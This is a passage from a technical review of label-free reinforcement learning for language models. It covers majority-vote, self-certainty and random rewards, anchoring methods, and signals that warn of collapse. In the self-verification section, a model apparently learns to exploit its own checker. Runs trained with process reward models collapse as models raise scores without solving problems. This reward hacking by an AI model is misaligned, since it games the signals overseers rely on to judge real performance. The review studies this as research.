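More rollouts shrink V, which is sampling noise, but have no effect on B.

| Rollouts in the vote | Vote wrong if ρ = 0.6 | Vote wrong if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 27% | 73% |
| 33 | 12% | 88% |
| 129 | 1% | 99% |

More rollouts make the majority vote less noisy, which helps when the leading answer is right and hurts when it is wrong. This may explain why two studies seem to disagree about how many rollouts to use. In the vote-reliability study, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct trained on AMC problems, 46.8% of which it could already solve, and it improved more steadily with votes among 64 rollouts than among 16. He et al. used harder problems and a weaker model, and found that more rollouts led to earlier collapse.

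The clearest case of a wrong majority taking over is a run on AIME 2025 with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The average share of rollouts that gave the most common answer approached one, though that answer was still almost always wrong. Accuracy fell to zero from only 0.8% before the run.

The study did not train a model on correct labels for comparison. But at a success rate of 0.8%, correct labels would produce no update for about 94% of groups of eight rollouts, whereas votes would often produce one. We should therefore expect votes to narrow a model's answers faster than correct labels would on problems it can hardly solve.

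Other scores in the study suggest that this uniformity is common on small problem sets. The researchers averaged accuracy over 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in an AIME set. Of the eight vote-trained models that did not collapse, five had scores that were multiples of 1/30, to within rounding (3.3% twice, 13.3%, 16.7% and 20.0%). By chance, this would happen to about one score in 30, and none of the ten scores before training was such a multiple. These five models probably solved each problem either on every attempt or on none, which would make their pass@32 equal to their pass@1. They had trained on the same 30 problems for 240 passes.

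Wrong votes appear to be a major cause of collapse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), supplying correct labels for selected problems with wrong votes substantially reduced collapse. But even with correct labels, ordinary GRPO tended to collapse on Phi4-mini-instruct when trained without a drift penalty.

### Votes against certainty

In the vote-reliability study, training collapsed more often with a certainty reward than with majority votes. The study covered 30 combinations of model and benchmark, with eight rollouts per problem in each update. Training collapsed in 11 combinations with the certainty reward, which was based on token entropy, and in three with majority votes.

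In *ECHO*, however, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that self-certainty rewards led to higher pass@16 than majority-vote rewards. They trained two models on each of two problem sets, and self-certainty gave the higher average over five benchmarks in all four cases, by 1.6 to 7.6 points. For Qwen3-8B trained on AIME 2024, majority-vote rewards lowered the average from 68.5% to 66.3%, while self-certainty rewards raised it to 73.9%.

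Zhao and colleagues also give scores on four of the five benchmarks for Qwen3-8B trained with correct labels. These scores average 80.5%, compared with 78.2% for self-certainty and 74.6% for votes. The comparison is only approximate because the untrained model's scores differ between the two sets of results (39.4% and 50.0% on AIME 2024, for example).

Certainty rewards and voting reduce different kinds of variety. Two rollouts with different answers can both earn a high certainty reward if the model wrote both confidently. Voting rewards only the most common answer, however confident the model was in the others, but doesn't constrain the wording. We should therefore expect certainty rewards to reduce entropy first and voting to reduce the range of answers first. Zhou and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. At almost the same pass@1 on AIME 2024, the model trained with voting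 had a much lower pass@16 than the one rewarded for low token entropy.

### Random rewards, clipping and Qwen

A random reward carries no information about the answer, so if training on one narrows a model, the cause must be the algorithm or the starting model. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested random and other flawed rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, changing only the reward between runs. Random rewards produced the large gain on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite.

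They also tracked whether the model's answers included code. Before training, the model wrote Python in 325 of its 500 MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code. These answers were correct much more often than those without code. After 150 steps, the results were as follows.

| Reward | Answers with code, out of 500 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 325 | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 237 | 78.2% |
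| Majority votes, stored from the starting model | 362 | 76.4% |
| Random | 410 | 65.0% |
| Match with a wrong majority answer | 430 | 73.6% |
| Answer in the required format | 466 | 71.4% |

Training on votes and training on correct labels led to almost the same accuracy, but votes made the model rely more on its dominant method, while correct labels left the two methods nearly balanced. That balance may have been temporary, because the use of code under correct labels rose sharply and then declined, and further training could have nearly eliminated it. The counts also cover only one answer per problem, so they do not show whether the model could still solve the same problem both ways.

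Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. The rule usually limits the increase in a token's probability to 20%, so a token at 0.80 can reach 0.96, while one at 0.05 can reach only 0.06. Random rewards raise and lower probabilities equally often, but clipping leaves common tokens more room to gain. When the researchers removed clipping, the use of code did not rise in the same way over 650 steps, and whether accuracy rose or fell varied by chance between runs.

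Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the experiment and also found that clipping narrows the model. Entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it. They show mathematically that without clipping, when a model chooses between two tokens, small random updates lower entropy on average if the likelier token has a probability below about 0.82, and raise it if the probability is higher. In a trained model, the top token often has a probability above this threshold, which fits the rise they observed.

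They dispute that clipping explains the gain in accuracy. In their runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation is weaker evidence than the runs, because random updates partly cancel over many steps while a steady bias accumulates. A bias 17 times smaller would match their cumulative effect after about 300 steps.

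The starting model also matters. Shao and colleagues found that flawed rewards that helped Qwen models often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains to test problems it had seen in pretraining, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces them to memorized shortcuts inside the model. If these explanations are right, random rewards can raise accuracy by concentrating the model's outputs on solutions it has memorized.

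However, memorization by Qwen cannot explain every gain. Chen, Li and colleagues trained a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with random rewards and no clipping, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions, and concluded that random rewards mainly help models that already solve most of the training problems.

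Most of these results concern accuracy on a single attempt. The closest evidence on pass@k is the loss Zhu and Kang found after training on consistently wrong labels. Those labels favoured particular wrong answers, so the result does not apply to random rewards.

### The matched comparisons together

| Reward | Experiment | Measure | Result | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four certainty rewards | Jin and colleagues, 100 steps | Trajectory entropy | 0.10–0.21 | 0.92 |
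| Two best certainty rewards | Jin and colleagues, 80 steps | Gain from pass@1 to pass@8 | 12.2–12.5 points | 12.9 points |
| Probability disparity | Jin and colleagues, 105 steps | pass@32, AIME 2024 | 60.0% | at least 80.0% |
| Self-certainty | Zhao and colleagues | Average pass@16 | 78.2% | 80.5% |
| Majority votes | Zhao and colleagues | Average pass@16 | 74.6% | 80.5% |
| Majority votes | Wilson and colleagues, 10 steps | pass@64, hard problems | 86.2% | 85.5% |
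| Majority votes | He and colleagues | Entropy | fell faster | fell more slowly |
| Stored majority votes | Shao and colleagues, 150 steps | Answers with code (65% before) | 72% | 47% |
| Random | Shao and colleagues, 150 steps | Answers with code (65% before) | 82% | 47% |

The evidence that certainty rewards narrow a model faster than correct labels is strong for entropy and moderate for pass@k. The narrowing is also faster when runs are compared at roughly equal accuracy. In the programming experiment, the run with probability disparity reached its peak accuracy of 15.0% around step 40, and its entropy at step 50 was about 0.76 to 0.80. The run with the test-based reward reached 15.4% at step 100, with an entropy of 0.92. Entropy started at 1.05, so probability disparity had removed about twice as much in half the steps. The loss of solvable problems appeared later, between steps 80 and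 105.

Correct feedback can also reduce entropy faster when each batch changes the model more. With three rounds of updates per batch instead of one, and a looser clipping limit, the test-based reward brought entropy down to 0.66 and raised accuracy to 17.7%. With the same number of rounds, self-certainty ended with entropy near zero and an accuracy of 9.2%.

Whether majority votes narrow a model faster than correct labels depends on the length of the run and the difficulty of the problems. After ten steps, there was no measurable difference in pass@64. Over longer runs, majority votes probably narrow the model faster, especially on problems where the majority is wrong. The evidence for this is the faster fall in entropy, the pass@16 losses that Zhou and colleagues found, and the all-or-nothing AIME scores. On easy problems there may be little difference, because votes and correct labels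 reward mostly the same rollouts. A long run comparing the two at equal pass@1, with hundreds of attempts per problem, would give a much firmer answer.

Random rewards do not consistently narrow a model faster than correct labels do. With clipping, they lower entropy and can strengthen a habit such as writing code, even in fairly short runs. Without clipping, entropy can rise and long runs can become unstable. In Jin and colleagues' programming experiments with a 16,000-token limit, the model trained on a random reward scored 27.5% on AIME 2024, close to the 29.8% achieved with the test-based reward. All four certainty rewards led to lower scores than the random reward, so in these experiments they did harm that random updates did not.

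## What can anchor training without labels

An anchor ties label-free training to something other than the current model's votes or confidence. It can be the starting model, a few true labels, a second version of each problem, or a separate check of the finished solution. Researchers mostly judge these methods by whether accuracy holds up over a long run, which rules out collapse but not a loss of reasoning diversity.

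### The starting model

Training usually keeps a model near its starting point by penalizing the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, with weight β. Whether this works depends on the size of the reward gap relative to β. Suppose the starting model gives its most common answer to a problem 40% of the time and the answer "1" once in a million attempts. Moving all probability onto an answer that started with probability q incurs a penalty of β·log(1/q). With β = 0.005 and a majority-vote reward, three possible outcomes compare as follows.

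| What the model does | Average reward | Penalty | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays as it was | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Always gives the original majority answer | 1 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Always answers 1 | 1 | 0.069 | 0.931 |

Always answering 1 and always giving the original majority answer both score more than twice as high as leaving the model unchanged. Answering 1 scores only 0.06 less than giving the majority answer, which is little protection if one answer for every problem is an easier rule to learn. With β = 1, always answering 1 would score −12.8, so the penalty would prevent this. But at that weight, even correct labels could multiply the odds of a right answer by only 2.7. When He and colleagues tuned the penalty and three other settings, nearly every run still got worse eventually, and the settings changed only how soon.

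The penalty is weaker still in the form that GRPO uses. Ye and colleagues point out that it is summed over every token, while a majority-vote reward depends only on the few tokens of the final answer. If r is the starting model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, the penalty for that token is r − log r − 1. Raising one answer token from a probability of 0.001 to nearly 1 adds a penalty of about 5.9, or 0.03 after multiplying by β = 0.005. Raising 1,000 reasoning tokens from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.72 after the same multiplication. The model therefore incurs the smallest penalty if it earns the reward by changing its answer and leaving its reasoning alone.

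Their measurements fit this argument. During majority-vote training, divergence from the starting model rose sharply on answer tokens and slowly on reasoning tokens. After ten passes through the MATH problems, with the penalty coefficient β fixed at 0.005, accuracy was near zero although overall divergence was still low. In one late solution, the model correctly derived a sum of −5/3 and then gave the answer 1. Training on self-certainty failed differently, with a spike in divergence that the same penalty did not prevent.

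The results for these runs include only accuracy. The closest evidence on the range of solutions comes from training with correct labels, where Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty on drift from the starting model lowered pass@128. So there is no good reason to expect that limiting this drift preserves the starting model's range of solutions.

### A few true labels

*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of labelled problems to decide which unlabelled ones to trust. In each epoch, the algorithm records a pass rate for every problem. For a labelled problem, this is the share of rollouts that are correct, and for an unlabelled one, it is the share that match the majority answer. The algorithm then computes the cosine similarity between each unlabelled problem's list of pass rates so far and the average list for the trusted problems, which at first are the labelled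 ones. It trains on an unlabelled problem if the similarity is among the highest or exceeds a threshold, and adds that problem to the trusted set. During a warm-up period, only labelled problems update the model.

If the trusted average is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, an unlabelled problem with rates of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 has a similarity of 0.999, and one with rates of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 has a similarity of 0.66. The method can therefore filter out problems on which agreement falls or fluctuates, but not those on which a wrong majority answer becomes more common at the same pace as the trusted average. A wrong majority with rates of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 has a similarity of 1.

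The main tests used Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The figures are average accuracies in per cent, over six mathematics benchmarks and over three benchmarks from other fields.

| Training problems | Mathematics | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, majority votes | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, majority votes | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
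| 4,000 labelled | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5 | 57.3 |

Mixing true labels with ordinary votes gained nothing over the labels alone, so having some correct rewards is not enough to make the votes useful. TraPO, which selects which votes to use, did improve on the labels alone. In mathematics, it achieved about 86% of the gain that true labels for the other 3,000 problems would have brought. The paper's abstract says that TraPO with 4,000 labels beats training on 45,000 "on all benchmarks", but in the paper's own results it is behind on AIME 2024 and AMC and level on Minerva.

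Accuracy on the 10% of unlabelled problems with the highest similarity scores was more than 40% above accuracy on the lowest 10%, so the score does help select better problems. Results were best when the algorithm used only the top 30% and got worse when it admitted more. The excluded problems probably include many on which the correct answer is in the minority. Excluding them prevents training from rewarding a wrong majority answer over the correct one, but it doesn't reinforce the correct answer.

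Yang and colleagues also derive a bound on the model's error. The bound tightens as the rollouts agree more, even if they agree on a wrong answer, so it relies on the labelled and unlabelled problems being alike. The method still worked when the problems differed somewhat. With 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other fields, it scored 56.9% in the other fields, compared with 57.8% when all 2,000 had labels.

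On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training without labels collapsed within tens of steps, while training with TraPO kept improving the model, much as training with correct labels did. This is good evidence that a few labels can stabilize training if the algorithm uses them to select problems. The results don't show whether the stabilized model still produces varied answers, because all are single-attempt accuracies.

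### A second version of the problem or the model

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, kept majority voting but took the vote from a different source. In their first method, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rephrases every question. The model in training answers both versions, and the majority answer to each version serves as the label for the other. In the second method, a slowly changing copy of the model, the teacher, answers the question and supplies the vote. After each step,

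teacher ← α · teacher + (1 − α) · current model

where α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. A third method combines the two. Here are the accuracies, in per cent, of Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 *DAPO* problems.

| Source of the label | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 | 20.6 |
| Vote on the same question | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
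| Vote on the rephrased question | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
| Teacher's vote | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| Teacher's vote on the rephrased question | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 | 15.1 |

Rephrasing is the weaker method. Training with it was stable on MATH but collapsed on the *DAPO* problems. When Ye and colleagues extended a run on MATH to ten passes, the outputs drifted towards high entropy. The method is probably weaker because both votes still come from the current model. Rephrasing a question may remove a mistake caused by its wording, but a model that answers 1 to everything will give the same answer to both versions.

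Part of the benefit also comes from having more questions. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the original and rephrased MATH questions together, with each version using its own vote. This raised average accuracy on the four mathematics benchmarks about two thirds as much as exchanging the votes did. For a Llama model, the share was 58%. Zhang and colleagues credit the exchange of votes with the "key role", but by these figures the additional questions account for more of the gain.

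The teacher's votes kept training stable on both sets of problems. Zhang and colleagues also froze the teacher at the starting model to test whether it has to change during training. This is close to storing the votes in advance, as Shafayat and colleagues did. When Qwen3-8B-Base was trained on the *DAPO* problems, average accuracy on the four benchmarks was 57.9% with ordinary votes, 58.5% with the frozen teacher and 61.3% with the slowly changing one. The frozen teacher's votes hardly became more accurate during training, while the changing teacher's improved steadily. Ordinary votes improved briefly, then fell to almost zero accuracy.

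A teacher that follows the model will eventually pick up its errors, so it matters how fast it follows. At α = 0.99, half of the weight in the teacher's parameters shifts to newer versions of the model in 69 steps. Over 300 steps, about the length of the *DAPO* runs, the schedule leaves roughly 22% of the weight on the starting model. The same schedule stretched over 1,000 steps would leave less than 1%. The method works as an anchor at the tested length, but a longer run would need a slower teacher to be anchored equally well.

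### A softer vote

Some methods still use the current model's vote as the training signal but limit the harm when that vote is wrong. Most of their components are not strictly anchors, because the signal still changes as the model changes.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that on the *DAPO* problems a model's pass@64 was far higher than its majority accuracy, so the correct answer was often among the samples but outvoted. The method treats every answer in the group as a possible label, computes the GRPO advantages for each, and averages them with weights that grow with the number of votes. Suppose eight rollouts give the answers A, B and C, and the weights are simply the vote shares.

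| Answer | Rollouts | Advantage with a plain vote | Advantage with weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +1.00 | +0.16 |
| B | 3 | −1.00 | −0.06 |
| C | 1 | −1.00 | −0.46 |

If B is correct, the weighted vote hardly lowers its probability, whereas a plain vote penalizes B as heavily as C. The weighted vote still makes the most common answer more likely, so it slows the feedback loop without stopping it.

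When even the most common answer has few votes, RESTRAIN also gives no reward and subtracts a constant from every rollout's advantage. Separately, it scales each problem's update by how strongly the starting model's answers agreed. This scale is a true anchor because it stays fixed throughout training, and Yu and colleagues found that fixed scales worked better than scales recomputed from the current model.

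Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on the *DAPO* problems, averaged 51.0% accuracy over six benchmarks with RESTRAIN and 51.4% with correct labels. The near tie depends on one science benchmark, MMLU-STEM, on which RESTRAIN scored 80.9% and correct labels 73.7%. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the averages were 46.1% for RESTRAIN, 49.0% for correct labels, 40.7% for stored votes and 40.0% for ordinary votes, so RESTRAIN still closed about two thirds of the gap between ordinary votes and correct labels. Yu and colleagues used pass@64 to argue for the method but tested the trained models only on pass@1, so we do not know whether those models can still produce the outvoted answers.

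*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a side effect of how GRPO scales rewards. If 16 of 32 rollouts give the most common answer, each of those 16 has an advantage of +1. If only 3 do, each has an advantage of +3.1, so GRPO reinforces individual rollouts most strongly when the vote is least reliable. The paper's method rewards an answer only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the next answer by more than 12.5 percentage points. It penalises answers that have less than 12.5% of the votes and that the model wrote with above-average entropy. A small additional term favours rollouts with low entropy.

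Suppose a model gives one wrong answer to a problem 40% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time, and many other wrong answers the rest of the time. The most common answer leads by only 10 points, which is below the 12.5 points required for a reward, so the method rewards neither of the two main answers. It still penalizes the rare answers, which shifts probability to the two common ones. If their ratio stays at four to three, the lead passes 12.5 points once the rare answers fall below 12.5% of the total, and the method then starts rewarding the wrong answer. Abstaining delays this, but it has a lasting benefit only if updates from other problems make the correct answer more likely in the meantime.

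With 32 rollouts per vote, this method raised the average pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B over five benchmarks from 41.6% under plain voting to 49.3%. Minerva accounts for 5.4 of the 7.7 points, because training with plain votes broke down there, and AIME 2025 accounts for another 2.0. The other three benchmarks hardly changed. This pattern is consistent with a method meant for weak majorities. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method averaged 29.0% over two benchmarks, against 28.4% for RESTRAIN, and each method scored higher on one of them. Yan and colleagues also report only pass@1.

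### Removing the answer from the update

Ye and colleagues found that collapse is concentrated in the answer tokens, so they propose outcome-masked GRPO. Each rollout's reward is its answer's share of the votes plus a bonus for a readable format. The update skips the tokens inside the answer box, so the reward changes only the reasoning before them.

To make the vote more reliable, the algorithm also shows the model pairs of its own solutions and asks for a short final answer for each pair. Eight solutions form 56 ordered pairs, which brings the total to 64 votes without requiring any new long solutions. When at least one solution in a pair was correct, the model came to choose the correct answer about 90% of the time. Each training step took 59 seconds, compared with 38 for plain voting.

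Training on MATH stayed stable for ten passes with this method. Without the mask, training collapsed again even with the softer reward and the additional votes, which suggests that those two parts do not provide the stability. A separate test applied only part of the usual update to the answer tokens. Training was stable at a quarter of the usual strength, got gradually worse at half and collapsed quickly at three quarters.

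The mask still helped with a stronger starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base. With plain votes, the model's score on the validation problems rose from 76.3% to a peak of 79.8% but ended at 75.1%. With the mask, it peaked at 80.6% and ended at 80.3%.

The paper's proof that masking prevents collapse onto one answer shows only that no update acts directly on the masked tokens. Their probabilities can still change, because they depend on the preceding reasoning and are computed with the same parameters. Solutions also often state the result just before the box, outside the mask. The evidence that masking works is therefore mainly experimental. It is fairly strong for models of up to 14 billion parameters, though most tests used models of 7 billion or fewer.

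### An outside check

Checking a solution can be much easier than finding one. He and colleagues tested a reward based on this difference. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 instances of Countdown, the number puzzle for which Zhou and Li counted valid solutions. After writing a solution, the model was then prompted again to judge whether the solution was correct, and its yes-or-no answer determined the reward.

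Both models reached higher accuracy with this reward than with a certainty reward based on trajectory entropy. The share of rewards that matched the truth fell around step 200, then recovered and stayed above one half. He and colleagues attribute the fall to the model exploiting its own checker. True accuracy rose throughout. A reward with this many errors can still improve a model if the errors do not consistently favour one kind of response, as the experiments with noisy labels also showed.

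Countdown is an unusually favourable case because its answers are much easier to check than to find. With four numbers, there are up to 7,680 ways to order them, choose the operations and place the brackets, but checking one expression takes three calculations. The model also checked its own answers, so the checker could change during training, unlike a program that does the arithmetic. He et al. found that instruction-tuned models coped better than base models with changes in the wording of the checking prompt.

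A checker can be separate from the model being trained and still be unreliable. Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with three separate process reward models, networks trained to score the steps of a solution. All three runs collapsed within 30 to 40 training steps, with validation accuracy falling from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2%. Reliability seems to depend on whether the model can raise its score without solving the problem, which is easier when a trained network scores reasoning style than when the score comes from a calculation.

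### Pass@k and the length of the runs

The best evidence on diversity comes from experiments that compared outcome masking with correct labels on pass@k. The figures below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, with k = 16 for the two AIME sets, 8 for AMC, and 4 for MATH-500 and GSM8K. For the last two rows, the model trained on the test problems themselves, without labels.

| Training problems and reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
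|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.6 | 46.3 | 56.8 |
| MATH, correct labels | 55.4 | 45.5 | 62.5 |
| MATH, majority votes | 52.5 | 42.2 | 61.5 |
| MATH, votes on rephrased questions | 53.4 | 43.5 | 60.0 |
| MATH, outcome masking | 55.5 | 46.3 | 62.1 |
| Test problems, majority votes | 47.3 | 37.0 | 52.2 |
| Test problems, outcome masking | 52.3 | 44.0 | 55.2 |

After training on MATH, outcome masking left pass@k within one point of the result with correct labels for all three models. Rephrasing did no better than plain votes on average, which supports the suspicion that models make the same errors on both versions of a question. The comparison understates the damage from collapse, because Ye and colleagues tested the best checkpoint from collapsed runs rather than the last.

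Results were less favourable when the models were trained directly on the test problems. Training on majority votes lowered pass@k for all three models. Masking reduced this narrowing but did not stop it. With masking, pass@k still fell for two of the models, by 2.3 and 1.6 points, although single-attempt accuracy rose on most benchmarks.

Two smaller results agree with the MATH runs. When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on plain majority votes, its average number of different answers per problem fell towards one, but with masking it stayed close to the level seen with correct labels. Of 93 problems from competitions newer than Qwen2.5-7B, that model solved 17 within 16 attempts after training with masking, 14 with correct labels and 6 with plain majority votes. The difference between masking and correct labels could easily be chance, but the gap between masking and plain majority votes is too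 large to dismiss.

For the drift penalty, TraPO, the teacher's votes, RESTRAIN, selective voting and self-verification, the label-free results cover only accuracy or stability. They are clearer evidence that an anchor can delay collapse than that it can prevent it. The runs with masking lasted up to about 590 steps, those with self-verification up to 600 and those with a teacher about 300. He and colleagues' most stable run without any of these anchors also looked healthy at those step counts, then collapsed at around 1,000. The studies use different settings, so their step counts are not strictly comparable, but no anchored run of known length lasted that long.

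Even a perfect anchor would only make label-free training equivalent to training on correct labels, which also narrows the range of a model's answers. Keeping valid answers varied requires something else as well, such as the bonus for rare answers that *MS-TTRL* added to self-verification.

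## Signals that moved before accuracy fell

When a model trains on its own votes, the reward can keep rising while accuracy falls, so it gives no warning of collapse. Testing on held-out problems with known answers reveals the fall only after it has begun, and such problems are scarce in the subjects where label-free training would be most useful.

A loss of diversity might show up before accuracy falls. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model on majority-vote rewards, correct answers became rarer on problems where the majority answer was wrong, while single-attempt accuracy was still rising. Measuring this requires the true answers, so a practical warning needs a signal that researchers can compute without them.

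### Strategies defined by gradients

Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, offer a theory of why a loss of diversity should come before a loss of accuracy. They start from the effect that training on one rollout has on another. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of rollout i. An update on rollout j, with advantage Aⱼ and learning rate η, moves the parameters by ηAⱼUⱼ. The log-probability of rollout i then changes by about

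η Aⱼ (Uᵢ · Uⱼ)

Rewarding one rollout makes the other more likely if the dot product Uᵢ · Uⱼ is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Huang and colleagues call two rollouts neighbours if their dot product is positive and their dot products with any third rollout in the sample differ by at most a fraction ε of the largest dot product. Rollouts with exactly the same neighbours form a strategy. This definition doesn't consider the content of the solutions, so the researchers checked it by having DeepSeek-V4-Pro sort correct MATH-500 solutions by method. Pairs that used the same method had much larger positive dot products than pairs that used different methods.

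Their main theorem concerns GRPO, the *DAPO* recipe and GSPO, a variant that applies clipping to whole responses. As long as accuracy stays above 0 and below 100%, one strategy comes to hold at least 1 − ζ of the probability on a given problem, with probability at least 1 − δ, where ζ and δ are small. This happens within a number of steps much smaller than the response length in tokens, and it lasts until about step 1/η. The theorem requires

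η ≪ clipping limit < 1 ≪ response length ≪ 1/η ≪ (response length)³

Their experiments used a learning rate η of 10⁻⁶, so 1/η is one million. A 1,000-token response meets the condition because its length cubed is one billion.

In this account, the strategy that takes over may not be the one that was most common at the start. Updates on other problems also raise or lower each strategy's probability, so a strategy that works on many problems gains over one that is correct but specialized. The proof assumes these interactions stay fixed while one strategy takes over.

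Huang and colleagues also prove that a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model may not stop the model from concentrating on one strategy if the penalty is weak relative to the gap in reward between strategies. With four strategies that start out equally likely and a penalty weight of β = 0.005, the ideal model gives 99.99% of the probability to a strategy whose effective reward is only 0.05 higher than the others'.

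The step from lost strategies to lost accuracy is much less convincing. A second theorem sets a minimum for the number of strategies a model can use across a test set of N problems:

[2ρm / (1 + ρ)²] · N^(a − γ)

Here m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem has at the start, ρ is the smallest starting probability of any strategy, a is accuracy, and γ is an upper limit on how often a strategy for one problem can produce the correct answer to another. Huang and colleagues argue that training eventually takes the model below this minimum, so accuracy must fall.

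But a model with only one strategy per problem can stay well above the minimum. With 500 problems, four equally likely starting strategies, 80% accuracy and γ = 0, the minimum is about 185, while one strategy per problem gives 500. A model can also earn the full reward by writing the same correct solution every time, so concentrating on one solution does not by itself force accuracy down.

The two proofs also conflict. In the first, strategy probabilities concentrate on one strategy during an early period, but the second relies on them staying very close to their starting values during that same period. Huang and colleagues take the conflict to mean that the model cannot remain accurate, but it could equally mean that one of the approximations fails.

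### The Mirrored Entanglement Index

Tracking strategies directly would require a full parameter gradient for every rollout, so Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper measure. They replace Uᵢ with vᵢ, the gradient of the rollout's log-probability with respect to the logits, which are the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities. For a group of G rollouts, the Mirrored Entanglement Index is

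MEI = ‖Σᵢ vᵢ‖² / Σᵢ ‖vᵢ‖²

If two rollouts have unrelated vectors of length 1, say (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vectors sum to (1, 1) and the index is 2/2 = 1. If both vectors are (1, 0), they sum to (2, 0) and the index is 4/2 = 2. For G vectors of equal length, the index equals 1 + (G − 1)c, where c is the average cosine between pairs, so it is about 1 for unrelated rollouts and G for perfectly aligned ones.

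Huang and colleagues set the alarm level at 1.013, three standard deviations from the baseline, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on three datasets before any reinforcement learning. With the 16 rollouts per problem they used in training, 1.013 corresponds to an average cosine of 0.0009. The same cosine among 64 rollouts would give 1.055, so anyone using a different group size would have to recalibrate the alarm.

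A model that chooses between two one-token answers shows why the index rises. The logit gradient for a sampled token has two entries. The entry for the sampled token is 1 minus its probability, and the entry for the other token is the negative of that other token's probability. The values below are the index averaged over groups of 16 samples.

| Probability of the more common answer | Average MEI |
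|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 3.4 |
| 99% | 13.7 |

At 99%, about 85% of groups contain 16 identical answers, and each of those groups has an index of 16. In this simple case, the index follows directly from entropy. The index could be more informative than entropy for long solutions, because differently worded rollouts may still have aligned gradients.

The index can be computed without ground-truth answers, but Huang and colleagues tested it only on runs that rewarded correct answers. They trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Phi-4-mini-reasoning, using the three algorithms above and GRPO with two kinds of drift penalty. In several runs, accuracy rose and later dropped abruptly. In the GRPO run they use to illustrate the alarm, the index passed 1.013 early in training and then surged before accuracy collapsed.

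This order of events supports using the signal as a warning, but Huang and colleagues do not report how many training steps passed between the signal and the fall in accuracy. A signal that appears while accuracy still has a long way to rise also gives little guidance on when to stop training. On the four-option GPQA questions, Huang and colleagues do not expect concentration to lead to collapse.

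### Balancing strategies during training

If collapse happens because the model loses strategies, preserving them should prevent it. Huang and colleagues test this with a method called Mesh Learning. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro writes four short descriptions of possible approaches to each problem, without calculations or answers. The model being trained then produces a separate group of rollouts for each approach.

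A second component keeps the approaches in balance. For each one, the algorithm averages the log-probability of its correct solutions and subtracts the average that the starting model gives to the same solutions. A softmax turns these four differences into shares pᵢ, and the training objective penalizes their distance from an even split:

penalty = μ · KL(uniform ‖ p), with μ = 10⁻⁵

If the four log-probabilities have risen by 2, 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The penalty pushes the first approach down and the others up, most strongly the two that have not grown. If all four rise by the same amount, the penalty does not change, so it does not hold back shared improvement.

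These are single-attempt accuracies in per cent, averaged over four attempts per problem. The middle column shows GRPO with the written approaches but without the balancing penalty.

| Model and test | GRPO | GRPO with written approaches | Mesh Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 81.6 | 81.6 | 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AIME 2026 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 13.3 |
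| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 73.4 |

The written approaches alone achieved almost nothing, so the gains depend on the balancing. For Qwen3-4B, Mesh Learning also raised pass@128 by 32.6 points on AIME 2026 and 28.8 on AIME 2025, and MEI stayed low and accuracy stayed stable in its runs. These results are better evidence than the theorems that the loss of strategies contributes to collapse, but they don't establish how early the index could be used to predict collapse in an ordinary run. The method also needs true answers to identify correct solutions and another model to suggest approaches, so it can't be applied directly to training on self-generated rewards.

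### Entropy before reinforcement learning

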